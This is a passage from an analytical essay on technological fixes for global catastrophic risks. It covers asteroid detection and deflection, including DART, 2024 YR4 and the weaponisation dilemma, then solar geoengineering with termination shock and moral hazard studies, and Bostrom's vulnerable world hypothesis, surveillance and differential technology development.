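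The crash changed Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes. That was 27 times the minimum, but the minimum was low. A more informative comparison is with the change of about seven minutes that would have occurred if the spacecraft had buried itself in the rock and passed on only its own momentum. The period changed by more than that because the crash threw debris off the surface, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos much harder than the spacecraft did. How much debris flies off depends on what an asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together, so another asteroid could respond quite differently.

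A successful deflection test also does not provide a working defence. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that about 60% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres across had not yet been found, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity currently had no way to deflect them.

### The warning about 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within a month it had reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines an asteroid's size with its chance of hitting Earth. Only two asteroids had gone above level 1 before, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier images of the object.

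Under rules agreed years earlier, IAWN warns the United Nations when an object more than 10 metres wide has a more than 1% chance of hitting Earth. It did so for the first time on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3%, estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and identified a band of possible impact sites from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Blast damage could have reached 50 km from the impact.

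According to the same notice, the odds might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall. Either change is normal as observations improve. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely, and Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 420,000 km with Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3.1% even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. A little more data can then shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

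The odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put them at 0.004% and reported no significant impact risk for the next century. IAWN had decided beforehand to issue another formal notice if the odds rose above 10% or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025), which helped keep governments from reacting to every daily change.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, which could have endangered satellites and any astronauts there. Telescopes on the ground lost sight of it in spring 2025 and will not see it again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope could still follow it. Webb's measurements in May 2025 led to an estimate of about 4% for the chance of a lunar impact. Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit,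 Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and also rules out any Earth impact for the next hundred years. NASA (2026) explained that astronomers now knew the asteroid's course better, and that the course itself had not changed.

### How the proposal does on the three rules

Asteroid defence does well on Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules for technological fixes. As with a vaccine, the technology itself produces most of the effect. If a spacecraft shifts an asteroid far enough, the asteroid misses Earth, and nobody on the ground has to obey a new law or change a habit. Success is also easy to judge, because astronomers in any country can check the new orbit.

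Asteroid surveys meet Sarewitz and Nelson's requirement for a standard technical core, but deflection does not. Astronomers have been cataloguing orbits for decades, and better telescopes keep improving the catalogue. Deflection has been tested only once, on one small asteroid. Sarewitz and Nelson would probably accept promises of results from the backers of surveys, but only promises of research from the backers of deflection.

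The rules do not settle whether asteroid surveys were worth funding. Newberry estimates that the surveys have cost about $600 million and saved a life, in expectation, for every $31,600. That is far less than the $9 million or so at which governments often value a life, but about nine times the $3,500 that the best charities need to save one. The estimate assumes that early detection gives only a 1 in 20 chance of averting the deaths, a figure Newberry admits is a placeholder. If the chance were 1 in 2, the cost per life would fall to about $3,200. So even in the field's best case, the value of finding asteroids depends heavily on a guess about what people could do after finding one.

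### The deflection dilemma

The most serious objection came from two supporters of asteroid surveys: Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University and famous popular writer, and Steven Ostro, a research scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They accepted that aiming would be harder than deflecting, but not by orders of magnitude. This is an unusually pure case of what Cremer and Kemp would later call response risk, because the remedy could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

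They were thinking mainly of nuclear explosions, which they considered the only method likely to be both strong enough and available soon. About 100 asteroids of around a kilometre were known at the time, and they estimated that roughly one a century would pass close enough for somebody to deflect it into Earth. One candidate, 1991 OA, would need explosions totalling only about 60 megatons in 2070. A full survey would help astronomers rule out natural impacts, but it would also make it much quicker to find an asteroid to use as a weapon. At the same rate, the 874 known today would offer about nine candidates a century.

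Sagan and Ostro therefore wanted to carry out the survey but postpone the deflection system until somebody found a threatening asteroid. Large ones would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would add little risk. The success of the surveys has since strengthened this argument. If the natural risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 km is now 1 in 120,000 per century, a system that eliminated it would still increase the overall risk if it added more than 1 in 120,000 to the chance of a similar impact, deliberate or accidental. Nobody can predict the behaviour of governments over a century precisely enough to rule out an increase that small.

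Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives the fullest reply in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. It argues that an asteroid is a poor weapon because it can be used only once, would devastate friends as well as enemies, and would take months or years to arrive, in full view of other countries' telescopes. A state with nuclear missiles gains little from it. Sagan and Ostro had a different kind of attacker in mind, and pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. But the best reply seems to me to be that a leader or cult that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons far cheaper.

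Founders Pledge also argues that a defender has the easier task, because the attacker must hit Earth while the defender can send the asteroid anywhere else. DART partly supports this, since its push was nearly five times stronger than the simplest calculation predicted. An unexpectedly strong push would help a defender but could make an attacker miss. However, an attacker could correct the course with further pushes. Sagan and Ostro described such a method, in which a series of small explosions "herds" the asteroid while operators track the result. The defender also needs their own deflection system, ready in time, and no country has one.

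According to a summary on the EA Forum, Ord wants research on deflecting asteroids and comets over 1 km, but perhaps only by methods that cannot change a trajectory accurately, because accurate methods could also be used to direct an object at Earth. Founders Pledge accepts that this danger could grow if people settle other parts of the Solar System, since a colony on Mars could bombard Earth without harming itself.

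Waiting makes less sense for small asteroids. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 only eight years before its possible impact. If the odds had still been high when it faded from view in 2025, ground-based telescopes could not have checked them until June 2028, leaving four and a half years to build, launch and deliver an impactor. A stock of small impactors would help in such a case but could do little to steer an asteroid a kilometre wide. The dilemma is therefore a good reason to hold back on nuclear deflection, but a much weaker reason to forgo further tests like DART.

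### Who would decide

No international body has the power to order a deflection. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues the warning, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it to member states. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of 20 space agencies, then advises on what spacecraft could do. According to Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids*, the group takes up a case when an asteroid more than 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. It met to discuss the asteroid 2024 YR4 and concluded that it was too early to plan a mission.

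Its role is only to advise. The decision would fall to whichever governments had a suitable rocket and spacecraft, acting alone or together. If they wanted to use a nuclear device, they would have to deal with the 1963 and 1967 treaties that forbid nuclear explosions and nuclear weapons in space. Sagan and Ostro presumed that states would relax these rules to save civilisation, but a 60-metre asteroid does not threaten civilisation, and states might disagree about whether it justified an exception.

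They might also disagree about the deflection itself. Deflection moves the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the planet, so a mission that fell short could spare one country and send the asteroid into another. The band of possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 crossed three continents. A government that launched an impactor would have changed the odds for people on all three, and engineers could have told it how far the asteroid would move, but that would not have settled whose risk it was entitled to raise.

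## Cooling the planet with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would reflect a small fraction of sunlight back into space, cooling the Earth while the greenhouse gases stay in the air. It is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because a fleet of aircraft could cool the planet without billions of people changing how they live. Deflecting an asteroid with a spacecraft would end a threat that nobody caused, whereas solar geoengineering would leave in place causes of climate change that people could stop.

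### How aerosol injection works

Stratospheric aerosol injection, the method that gets the most attention, imitates large volcanic eruptions. High-flying jets would release sulphur dioxide, or another substance, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Sulphur dioxide turns into fine droplets of sulphuric acid, which spread round the globe on the wind and scatter some incoming sunlight. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) puts the cost of a very large programme at $50 billion for the hardware and $12.5 billion a year to run it, based on the highest estimates then available. That is a small fraction of the cost of replacing the world's energy system.

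The particles drift towards the poles and fall out of the sky, so the jets have to keep replacing them. Parker and Irvine use an "e-folding time" of one year, meaning the amount left shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every year. A month after the last flight, 92% of the particles would remain, falling to about 37% after a year and 5% after three.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than aerosols, which do nothing to remove it. It also dissolves in seawater and makes the oceans more acidic, which harms marine life. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra report in *Double Catastrophe* (2013) that aerosol injection could speed up this acidification, because a cooler planet's oceans and forests absorb more of the carbon that people emit. They also expect damage to the ozone layer and a whiter sky. Rainfall would change too, because less water evaporates from a cooler surface. Regions that depend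 on the monsoon would probably get less rain if the programme were large.

### Whether heat is the problem

The geographer Mike Hulme argued in *Can Science Fix Climate Change?* (2014) that aerosol injection addresses the wrong problem. He calls the technology undesirable, ungovernable and unreliable. His subtitle, "A Case Against Climate Engineering", reverses the title of the physicist David Keith's *A Case for Climate Engineering* (2013).

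He thinks solar geoengineering is undesirable because it treats the planet's average temperature as the thing to control. People suffer from particular floods, droughts and heatwaves, and how badly they suffer depends on how poor and exposed they are. He thinks it is ungovernable because countries have no fair way to agree on a target temperature. And he thinks it is unreliable because nobody can find out how it would affect regional weather without doing it to the whole planet for years. Rittel and Webber saw the same difficulty with trials in every wicked problem.

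Hulme's charge is better than a general complaint that the climate is complex, because he says what the engineers have left out and why it matters. But there is a reason to target average temperature. Parker and Irvine cite research finding that warming of 2 °C instead of 1.5 °C could bring significantly worse heatwaves, coral bleaching and losses to tropical farming. Cooling could therefore help many of the people Hulme worries about, even though it would leave them just as poor. His point about government is harder to answer, since a lower global average temperature would do little to help a country that lost its monsoon rain.

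In a more political objection, the geographer Andreas Malm argues in *The Future Is the Termination Shock* (2022) that solar geoengineering would treat the symptoms of the climate crisis and leave its causes in place. He questions what he calls the "rationalist-optimist" case, in which aircraft hold off the worst heat while society makes deep cuts in emissions.

Keith is one of the best-known defenders of that case. He regards solar geoengineering as a supplement to emission cuts, not a replacement for them. His main reason is that carbon dioxide from past emissions will go on warming the planet for hundreds or even thousands of years, even if new emissions end. If he is right, cutting emissions alone would leave a great deal of harm untreated, and Malm's complaint about symptoms loses much of its force. But governments that could cool the planet cheaply might still stop making the expensive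 cuts.

The philosopher Rupert Read makes a similar complaint about longtermists in general. In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, he claims that they treat climate breakdown as a minor issue because they expect innovation in rich countries to save humanity. In a shorter version for The Conversation, he names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among those who urge people to worry less about the climate.

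Read treats two claims as one. The first is that longtermists rank climate change below other dangers because they doubt that it would kill everybody, and many of them do say this. The second is that they trust technology to solve it, for which his evidence is thinner. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, partly because rich countries innovate more. That view is unattractive, but it doesn't concern how to deal with climate change. Read never mentions geoengineering, the obvious example, and the researchers on catastrophic risk who have examined it are wary of it. His own proposal, to reduce humanity's technological power and move towards local control and small farms, also has to address Keith's point about the carbon dioxide already in the air.

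### If the flights stopped

Those researchers worry most about termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme stopped suddenly. Parker and Irvine report that in climate models, when the amount of energy reaching the Earth changes abruptly, about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

If aerosols are offsetting 2 °C of eventual warming, the flights stop for good, carbon dioxide levels stay the same and, for simplicity, the particles vanish at once, the planet warms by 0.5 °C after one year, 1 °C after a decade and 1.5 °C after a century. In the optimistic emissions scenario that Parker and Irvine use for comparison, warming never exceeds about 0.2 °C per decade, and in the most extreme one it peaks at about 0.5 °C per decade. Warming in the decade after termination would therefore be twice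 as fast as in the worst decade of very high emissions. Baum and colleagues cite simulated warming of around 2 °C per decade. By the same rule of thumb, the aerosols would have to be offsetting about 4 °C to produce that rate.

Parker and Irvine base their case on the particles leaving the stratosphere gradually. After three months, 78% would remain. Even if the other 22% had disappeared on the first day, their loss would eventually cause only 0.44 °C of warming, and less than a quarter of that, or 0.11 °C, would have occurred within the three months. If the jets resumed flying by then, the interruption would do little harm.

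Termination shock therefore requires three things: aerosols offsetting a lot of warming, a sudden stop, and nobody restarting for many months. Parker and Irvine think governments could make such a long interruption very unlikely. Jets could fly from many airfields, several countries could keep spare aircraft, and each would have an overwhelming reason to step in. Money would rarely be the obstacle. Parker and Irvine calculate that the combined output of the world's twenty largest economies would have to fall by more than 90% before a programme cost 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

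They also doubt that political opponents would end a programme abruptly. Opponents would more likely want it phased out gradually, just as people who object to a nuclear power station want it decommissioned safely. A government that did want a sudden stop would have to prevent every other capable country from continuing the programme.

Parker and Irvine admit that if no single country can stop the programme, a poor country that blames it for a drought can't stop it either. A careful exit would also take a century in the example, because operators would have to phase out 2 °C of cooling while keeping the extra warming to 0.2 °C per decade. They are right that solar geoengineering can eventually be stopped, but few governments have kept any policy going for a hundred years.

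The reassurance also rests on precautions that governments might not take. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the flood defences of New Orleans, which failed during Hurricane Katrina, and the Fukushima nuclear plant, which was not ready for a tsunami. In both cases people had good reason to prepare but didn't. The comparison with economic output shows that a damaged country could afford the flights, but not that it would still have pilots, fuel and working airfields after a war.

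A small programme would largely avoid all of this. Parker and Irvine tentatively put the threshold for danger at a few tenths of a degree of cooling, because suddenly stopping a programme below that level would add no more than about 0.2 °C of warming in a decade. Keith's supplement to rapid emission cuts could perhaps stay close to that threshold. A programme that replaced emission cuts would exceed it by a growing margin, because every extra tonne of carbon dioxide would add to the warming that the aerosols had to offset.

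### Two disasters at once

Parker and Irvine make an exception for a catastrophe that disables every country able to fly the jets. Baum and colleagues had examined that case five years earlier. Seth Baum and Jacob Haqq-Misra belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so this was existential risk researchers studying the danger in a remedy, which Cremer and Kemp say the field seldom does.

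In a scenario described by Baum and colleagues, the world relies on aerosols for cooling and keeps emitting carbon dioxide. Then a pandemic kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. The survivors live in isolated farming districts without fuel or fertiliser, and might manage, since people farmed by hand for most of history. But nobody is flying the jets that spray the aerosols, so temperatures start to climb by several degrees per decade. A few very hot days while crops are seeding can ruin a harvest. Farmers struggle to know what to plant, and may not have the right seed. Baum and colleagues call this a "double catastrophe" and say they cannot rule out human extinction.

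They describe this as an exploratory sketch and give no probabilities. A smaller disaster would be less dangerous, because countries elsewhere could restart the flights. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would first cool the planet sharply, then clear at the same time as the aerosols. A society spared decades of warming might also be stronger when disaster came.

Their rule is to choose whichever option makes the permanent loss of advanced civilisation less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance this century of a disaster bad enough to ground every jet, and that civilisation would fail to recover in 10% of such cases without termination shock and in 30% with it. Relying on aerosols would then add 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percentage points, to the risk of permanent collapse. Under this rule, aerosols are worth using only if they reduce the risk of climate change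 itself ending civilisation by more than that. Nobody knows either figure well enough to compare them. The rule also gives no weight to the people who would die from ordinary heat and hunger in the meantime, whom any real government would have to consider.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, identify four ways aerosol injection could add to catastrophic risk. It could directly cause an ecological disaster, which they consider highly unlikely. It could make another disaster worse. It could strain systems such as agriculture until failures spread from one system to the next. Finally, it could create latent risk, a danger that lies dormant until something sets it off. They worry most about latent risk, which they compare to a sword of Damocles over the planet.

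The operators would need considerable skill to respond to a volcanic eruption. Volcanic particles would add to the cooling, so the operators would have to cut back their own particles within weeks. They might also have to release more in the hemisphere opposite the eruption, because a large temperature difference between north and south disrupts rainfall. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments could agree on these changes quickly enough.

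They do not conclude that solar geoengineering would be worse than the warming it is meant to counter. They think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but that it is optimistic to expect so much cooperation, and they call heavy reliance on aerosols imprudent for now. This is close to what Parker and Irvine's figures imply, although the two papers differ greatly on how far governments can be trusted to run such a programme properly.

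### Whether a remedy weakens the will to cut emissions

Much depends on continued emission cuts, and the prospect of solar geoengineering might discourage them. Researchers call this concern "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where a householder with a fire policy may take less care to prevent fires.

The earliest test with real money contradicted the fear that learning about aerosol injection makes people do less to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz reported it in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, a 2015 working paper that a journal published the following year. They recruited people from a German online panel and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group read about climate change. The second read the same text and a description of aerosol injection, including its risks and benefits. The third read a longer text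 about climate change, in case length alone made a difference. Everyone then received €10 and could keep it or spend some of it on carbon offsets, at €1 for each 50 kg of carbon dioxide.

Among the 658 people in the final sample, those who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the first group and 4.22 in the third. These differences could have been due to chance. But after adjusting for other factors, Merk and colleagues found that reading about aerosols raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase that contradicts the moral hazard argument's prediction. They suggest that people found the technology threatening and wanted to make it unnecessary.

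The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence against a fall. Merk and colleagues adjusted for some factors, such as whether people felt morally obliged to help, using questions that participants answered after the reading. The reading could have changed those answers, in which case adjusting for them can distort the comparison. The researchers also excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they had gone too fast to have read the text or had answered "don't know" to a key question.

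A larger American experiment found no effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested 2,284 people and hid the purpose of the study. Everyone read a short text about abortion, another about gene editing and a third about solar geoengineering, ordinary climate policy or racism, depending on the group. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give it to one of three charities. Of those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who had read about ordinary climate policy and 14.8% of those who had read about racism. The groups also did not differ significantly in clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax or plans to cut personal emissions.

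Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had planned for this outcome, so they could also say how large an effect they had ruled out. Reading about geoengineering changed the chance of a climate donation by less than five percentage points. Only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so even a change just under five points would equal nearly a third of the donors.

Merk and Wagner (2023), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, studied the same question on Facebook, with about 340,000 observations. They ran advertisements for a large American environmental group and counted how many people "liked" its page or signed up for its newsletter. In the broadest audience, an invitation to support "rational policy" drew likes from 1.61% of people when it mentioned solar geoengineering and 1.76% when it mentioned clean technology. Only extreme messages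 made a noticeable difference. Liking a page takes almost no effort, so the study adds more scale than depth to the earlier findings.

These experiments make it unlikely that a balanced paragraph about aerosols turns ordinary people against climate action. But the critics mainly fear what governments and companies would do. Olaf Corry made this objection in October 2025 in an online discussion of a later survey experiment, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. He doubts that public opinion decides whether emission cuts go ahead. Merk and colleagues had already conceded that politicians and interest groups might react differently from their participants. The participants were also reading about a technology that did not exist. A finance minister deciding whether to pay for closing gas plants after twenty years of successful cooling would be in a very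 different position.

### Research, bans and business

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to fund its development, grant patents on it, or deploy it. They would also ban outdoor experiments and oppose the technology in international bodies. Biermann and colleagues argued that nobody could govern it fairly and that hoping for it would weaken the commitment to cut emissions. Stuff, a South African technology site, reported that 60 scientists backed the proposal.

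The first of those reasons is stronger than the second, given the experiments so far. But Parker and Irvine's precautions depend on people discovering bad side effects early, while a programme is still small enough to switch off, and a ban on outdoor tests would make that harder if some country later went ahead anyway. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* rejects both a ban and unregulated research, and calls for regulated research that several countries run together.

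Governments have taken different approaches. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, announced projects worth about £57 million on ways to cool the climate, including small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back for study, without releasing any. The British government said at the time that it had no plans to deploy the technology. African environment ministers have called for a non-use agreement. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather or climate, a year after Tennessee passed a similar ban. Some supporters of those laws believed in the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

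Stardust, a company founded in Israel, raised $60 million from private investors in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. The company says that governments should decide whether anyone uses it, but its investors will make money only if some government concludes that it needs the particle. They therefore have a stake in how people describe the climate problem, much as the biologists at Asilomar had in how people described the dangers of genetic engineering.

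Control by a single company or country would also remove the protection that Parker and Irvine rely on, that others can take over. Baum and colleagues expect a programme run by one "rogue actor", perhaps with a billionaire's money, to be especially prone to interruption, because the funder could lose interest or other states could force a stop. They add that a programme that breaks down early will at least not have had time to hide much warming.

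## Preventing dangerous inventions by surveillance

Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if somebody found a way to do enormous harm with almost no equipment. Such a person would be harder to detect than a billionaire trying to cool the planet alone, who would need jets, pilots and airfields that other countries would see. One response Bostrom considers is constant surveillance of everyone on Earth.

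### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one only by luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

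His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In his version, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The American government might close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government also could not remove all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

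Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

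He describes four kinds of vulnerability and gives each an example:

- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups become able to cause mass destruction.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon, perhaps because whoever attacks first will survive.
- **Worse global warming:** a great many people each profit from a slightly harmful act, and the combined effect devastates civilisation.
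- **Surprising strangelets:** well-meaning people go ahead with something that has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

Experts sometimes underestimate how destructive an invention will be, even if that sounds far-fetched. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 6 megatons, but it produced 15.

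Bostrom argues that two new capacities together would protect the world against most of these dangers. The first is preventive policing that could stop almost any individual from carrying out a highly illegal act. The second is global governance that could stop states from attacking one another or leaving the burden of cooperation to others. Surveillance is part of the first and mainly addresses the "easy nukes" case. It would do little to prevent a first strike by a government, and he concedes that stronger control at home might make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Limiting climate change doesn't usually require surveillance either, since emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

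### The high-tech panopticon

A panopticon is a prison in which a guard can see into every cell. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send recordings to a data centre. Software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

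He writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored continuously for less than 1% of global GDP. At that price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks such a system could still save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons.

The paper contains more reservations than its critics usually mention. Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The paper "offers no judgment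 about the overall balance" between these dangers and the benefits.

He does give a reason not to wait until the danger is plain. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would have days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, so governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and risky even if nobody intended to switch the system fully on.

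### Counting attackers and false alarms

The case for preventive policing depends on how small chances add up. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63%. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a disaster falls to about 1%.

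But that is 1% every year. Over a century it adds up to about 63%, the same risk as in a single year without the police. To keep the total at 1% for the whole century, the police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

Bostrom's own assumption is more pessimistic. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack whatever the punishment. If all 8 billion people had access to the technology, there would be at least 8,000 such attackers, and police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80. If each of those 80 had a bomb, they could destroy 80 cities. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, one attacker would be enough, so police could miss only one attempt in 800,000 to hold the chance of disaster to 1%. He points out that even well-run states have never eliminated murder.

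Surveillance would also lead to false accusations. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the world's population in a year, it would flag 8 million people, or about 1,000 for each of the 8,000 attackers. Bostrom expects that if "easy nukes" had already ruined a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. The software would flag ten times that many.

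In his panopticon, a flag leads first to a conversation, and most people could clear themselves in minutes. But the tags would record all day, so the error rate might apply to each day instead of each year. Spending ten minutes on each of 8 million daily false alarms would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could employ that many, but the harder problem is that an officer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

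The surveillance system itself could be the greater danger. Bostrom says that the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If that probability is 10%, the expected benefit in the first example shrinks from 62 percentage points to about 6. The danger of tyranny would not shrink, because governments would have to build the system before they knew whether they needed it. People could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, since his threshold is well short of extinction. But a worldwide tyranny with this system might last for ever, in which case it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

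He offers two replies. First, engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it, and each saw only the information it needed. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, since governments do seize powers quickly in emergencies. But a less careful government could later inherit the cameras that a careful one installed. Constant monitoring might also radicalise some of the people living under it, and so create more attackers.

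### Whether the hypothesis presumes its answer

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods discuss Bostrom's earlier work and Phil Torres's work, and object that such reasoning presents mass surveillance and incarceration as "the only apparent way" to stop malicious people in time. Hobson and Corry's worry about who gains power by acting in humanity's name applies here too, since Bostrom writes that, as far as this argument goes, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else.

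Bostrom's definitions make the complaint more plausible. He defines the semi-anarchic default condition as weak policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives, and a vulnerable world as one that will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves that condition. Anyone who accepts this description has already accepted that the remedy is stronger policing, stronger governance or more uniform motives. This is close to what Dobbins meant when he said that solutionism presumes the problem instead of investigating it.

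Bostrom defends his argument as conditional. He claims that if the urn contains a black ball, only these changes would provide general protection, but he leaves open whether the urn contains one and whether the protection would outweigh the drawbacks. He also accepts that a vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable defence. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and vetting laboratory staff.

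This is a good answer to anyone who says he has called for a police state, but a weaker one to the complaint about emphasis. His summary for policymakers says that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". By his own account, the paper says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them. Even though the argument is conditional, it can lead a hurried official to think about surveillance first.

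He does consider a less intrusive remedy, reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He thinks halving that number would reduce the "easy nukes" risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one attacker could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody, a range of almost four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it prevents devastation in about 8% of cases.

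The same calculation also weakens the case for surveillance. Stopping 99% of attackers reduces their number by two orders of magnitude, which would prevent devastation in only about half the cases. Bostrom's argument therefore requires nearly perfect policing, and does not show that good but imperfect surveillance would make the world safe.

Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he grants that Bostrom never claims the world is in fact vulnerable. But he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also worries that, just as lawyers say "bad cases make bad law", people may plan badly for the future if they concentrate on very unlikely extremes.

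The lack of a trend is reassuring about dangers that grow gradually but not about sudden ones. A chart of the largest explosions up to 1944 would have shown no sign of Hiroshima. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen expects that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for causing a catastrophe cheaply. But he admits that this belief depends heavily on intuition, and that people with different training have different intuitions.

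### Changing the order of inventions

The field's main alternative to watching everybody is differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name three kinds of protective technology that governments and funders could speed up while delaying dangerous ones. Safety technologies, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm without changing its source. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power can when it replaces coal.

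Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives a historical example in his own chapter on *Differential Technology Development*. He sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas.

Developing protective technology has an advantage over restraint, because a single funder may be enough to create it, whereas restraint requires everyone able to develop a dangerous technology to hold back. Having many potential funders makes a protective technology more likely, just as having many potential attackers makes an attack more likely. If a hundred funders each have an independent 5% chance of backing a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

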